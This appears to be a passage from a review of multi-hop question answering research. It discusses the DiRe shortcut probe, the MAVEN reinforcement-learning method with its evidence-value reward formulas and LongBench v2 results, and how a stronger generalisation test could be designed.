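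The results were better for supporting sentences. BERT's DiRe score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 54.6, while its full-context score dropped by only one point. But a lower DiRe score could mean the model has become worse at handling partial contexts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the DiRe scores for answers were only 9 to 12 before the method was applied. Trivedi and colleagues, who trained their model on partial contexts, got 63.4 on the same dataset. The difference in set-up probably explains most of that gap.

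### Rewarding facts that help only together

Gao and Marttinen (2026) applied a related idea to current language models in *MAVEN*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards useful steps, to train models to answer questions about long documents. The model keeps a list of evidence and can add a passage, drop one, or explain how two passages fit together.

A second language model, which doesn't change during training, measures how useful the evidence is. If ℓ(E) is how surprising that model finds the right answer given evidence E, the value of the evidence is approximately

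V(E) = (ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(no evidence).

A value of 0 means that the evidence doesn't help, and 1 means that it makes the answer certain. Before training, Gao and Marttinen discarded every question for which one piece of evidence gave more than 80% of the value of all the evidence together. They also rewarded the model for linking two passages that were worth more together than separately. For a list of just two passages A and B, the reward is

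V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B), or 0 if that is negative.

Two invented questions show how these rules work:

| Question | V(A) | V(B) | V(A and B) | Largest single share | Kept? | Link reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both passages | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% | Yes | 0.5 |
| B is almost enough alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 88% | No | 0 |

The filter should also remove many questions where the measuring model already knows one of the facts, since the other fact then provides most of the value. But the model being trained may still know some of the facts in the remaining questions.

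Gao and Marttinen trained three models on 9,000 questions, two thirds of them from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, and tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on LongBench v2:

| Model | Before training | Rewarded only for right answers | Best other comparison method | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9% | 32.0% | 33.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 43.5% |
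| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7% | 43.5% | 44.8% | 48.8% |

All the trained versions used the same filtered questions, so MAVEN's lead comes from its rewards, not the filter. The filter may still have helped, but no version was trained on unfiltered questions to test this. Training on the filtered questions with rewards only for right answers made little difference to the two larger models.

### Do the improvements carry over to new data?

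MAVEN's accuracy gains carry over to benchmarks it didn't train on, but higher accuracy there doesn't necessarily mean more joint reasoning. Many LongBench v2 questions can still be answered after a random fifth of the document is removed, so a model can improve on them without depending on several facts. RULER, another of the benchmarks, includes tasks that mainly involve finding a single item in a long text.

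Gao and Marttinen measured evidence use on 150 held-out questions. MAVEN selected more of the marked supporting facts and kept fewer distractors than the other methods. However, these questions came from the same three datasets, and their distractors were made in the same way as in training. A model can also select the right facts without combining them, as the high supporting-fact scores on the DiRe probe showed.

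The earlier remedies have the same limitation. Jiang and Bansal tested their models on fakes made by the same program as the training fakes, and Guo and colleagues trained and probed each model on the same dataset. When Min and colleagues tested their retrained model on a different set of distractors, the original ones, it scored lower than before.

A stronger test would be to train one model with a remedy and another without it, then remove facts from a dataset that neither has seen. Preferably, this dataset would have invented facts and a different kind of distractor. If the remedy taught joint reasoning, the first model should answer more questions correctly with the full context and lose more of those answers when any one fact is missing. A control deletion should affect both models about equally.
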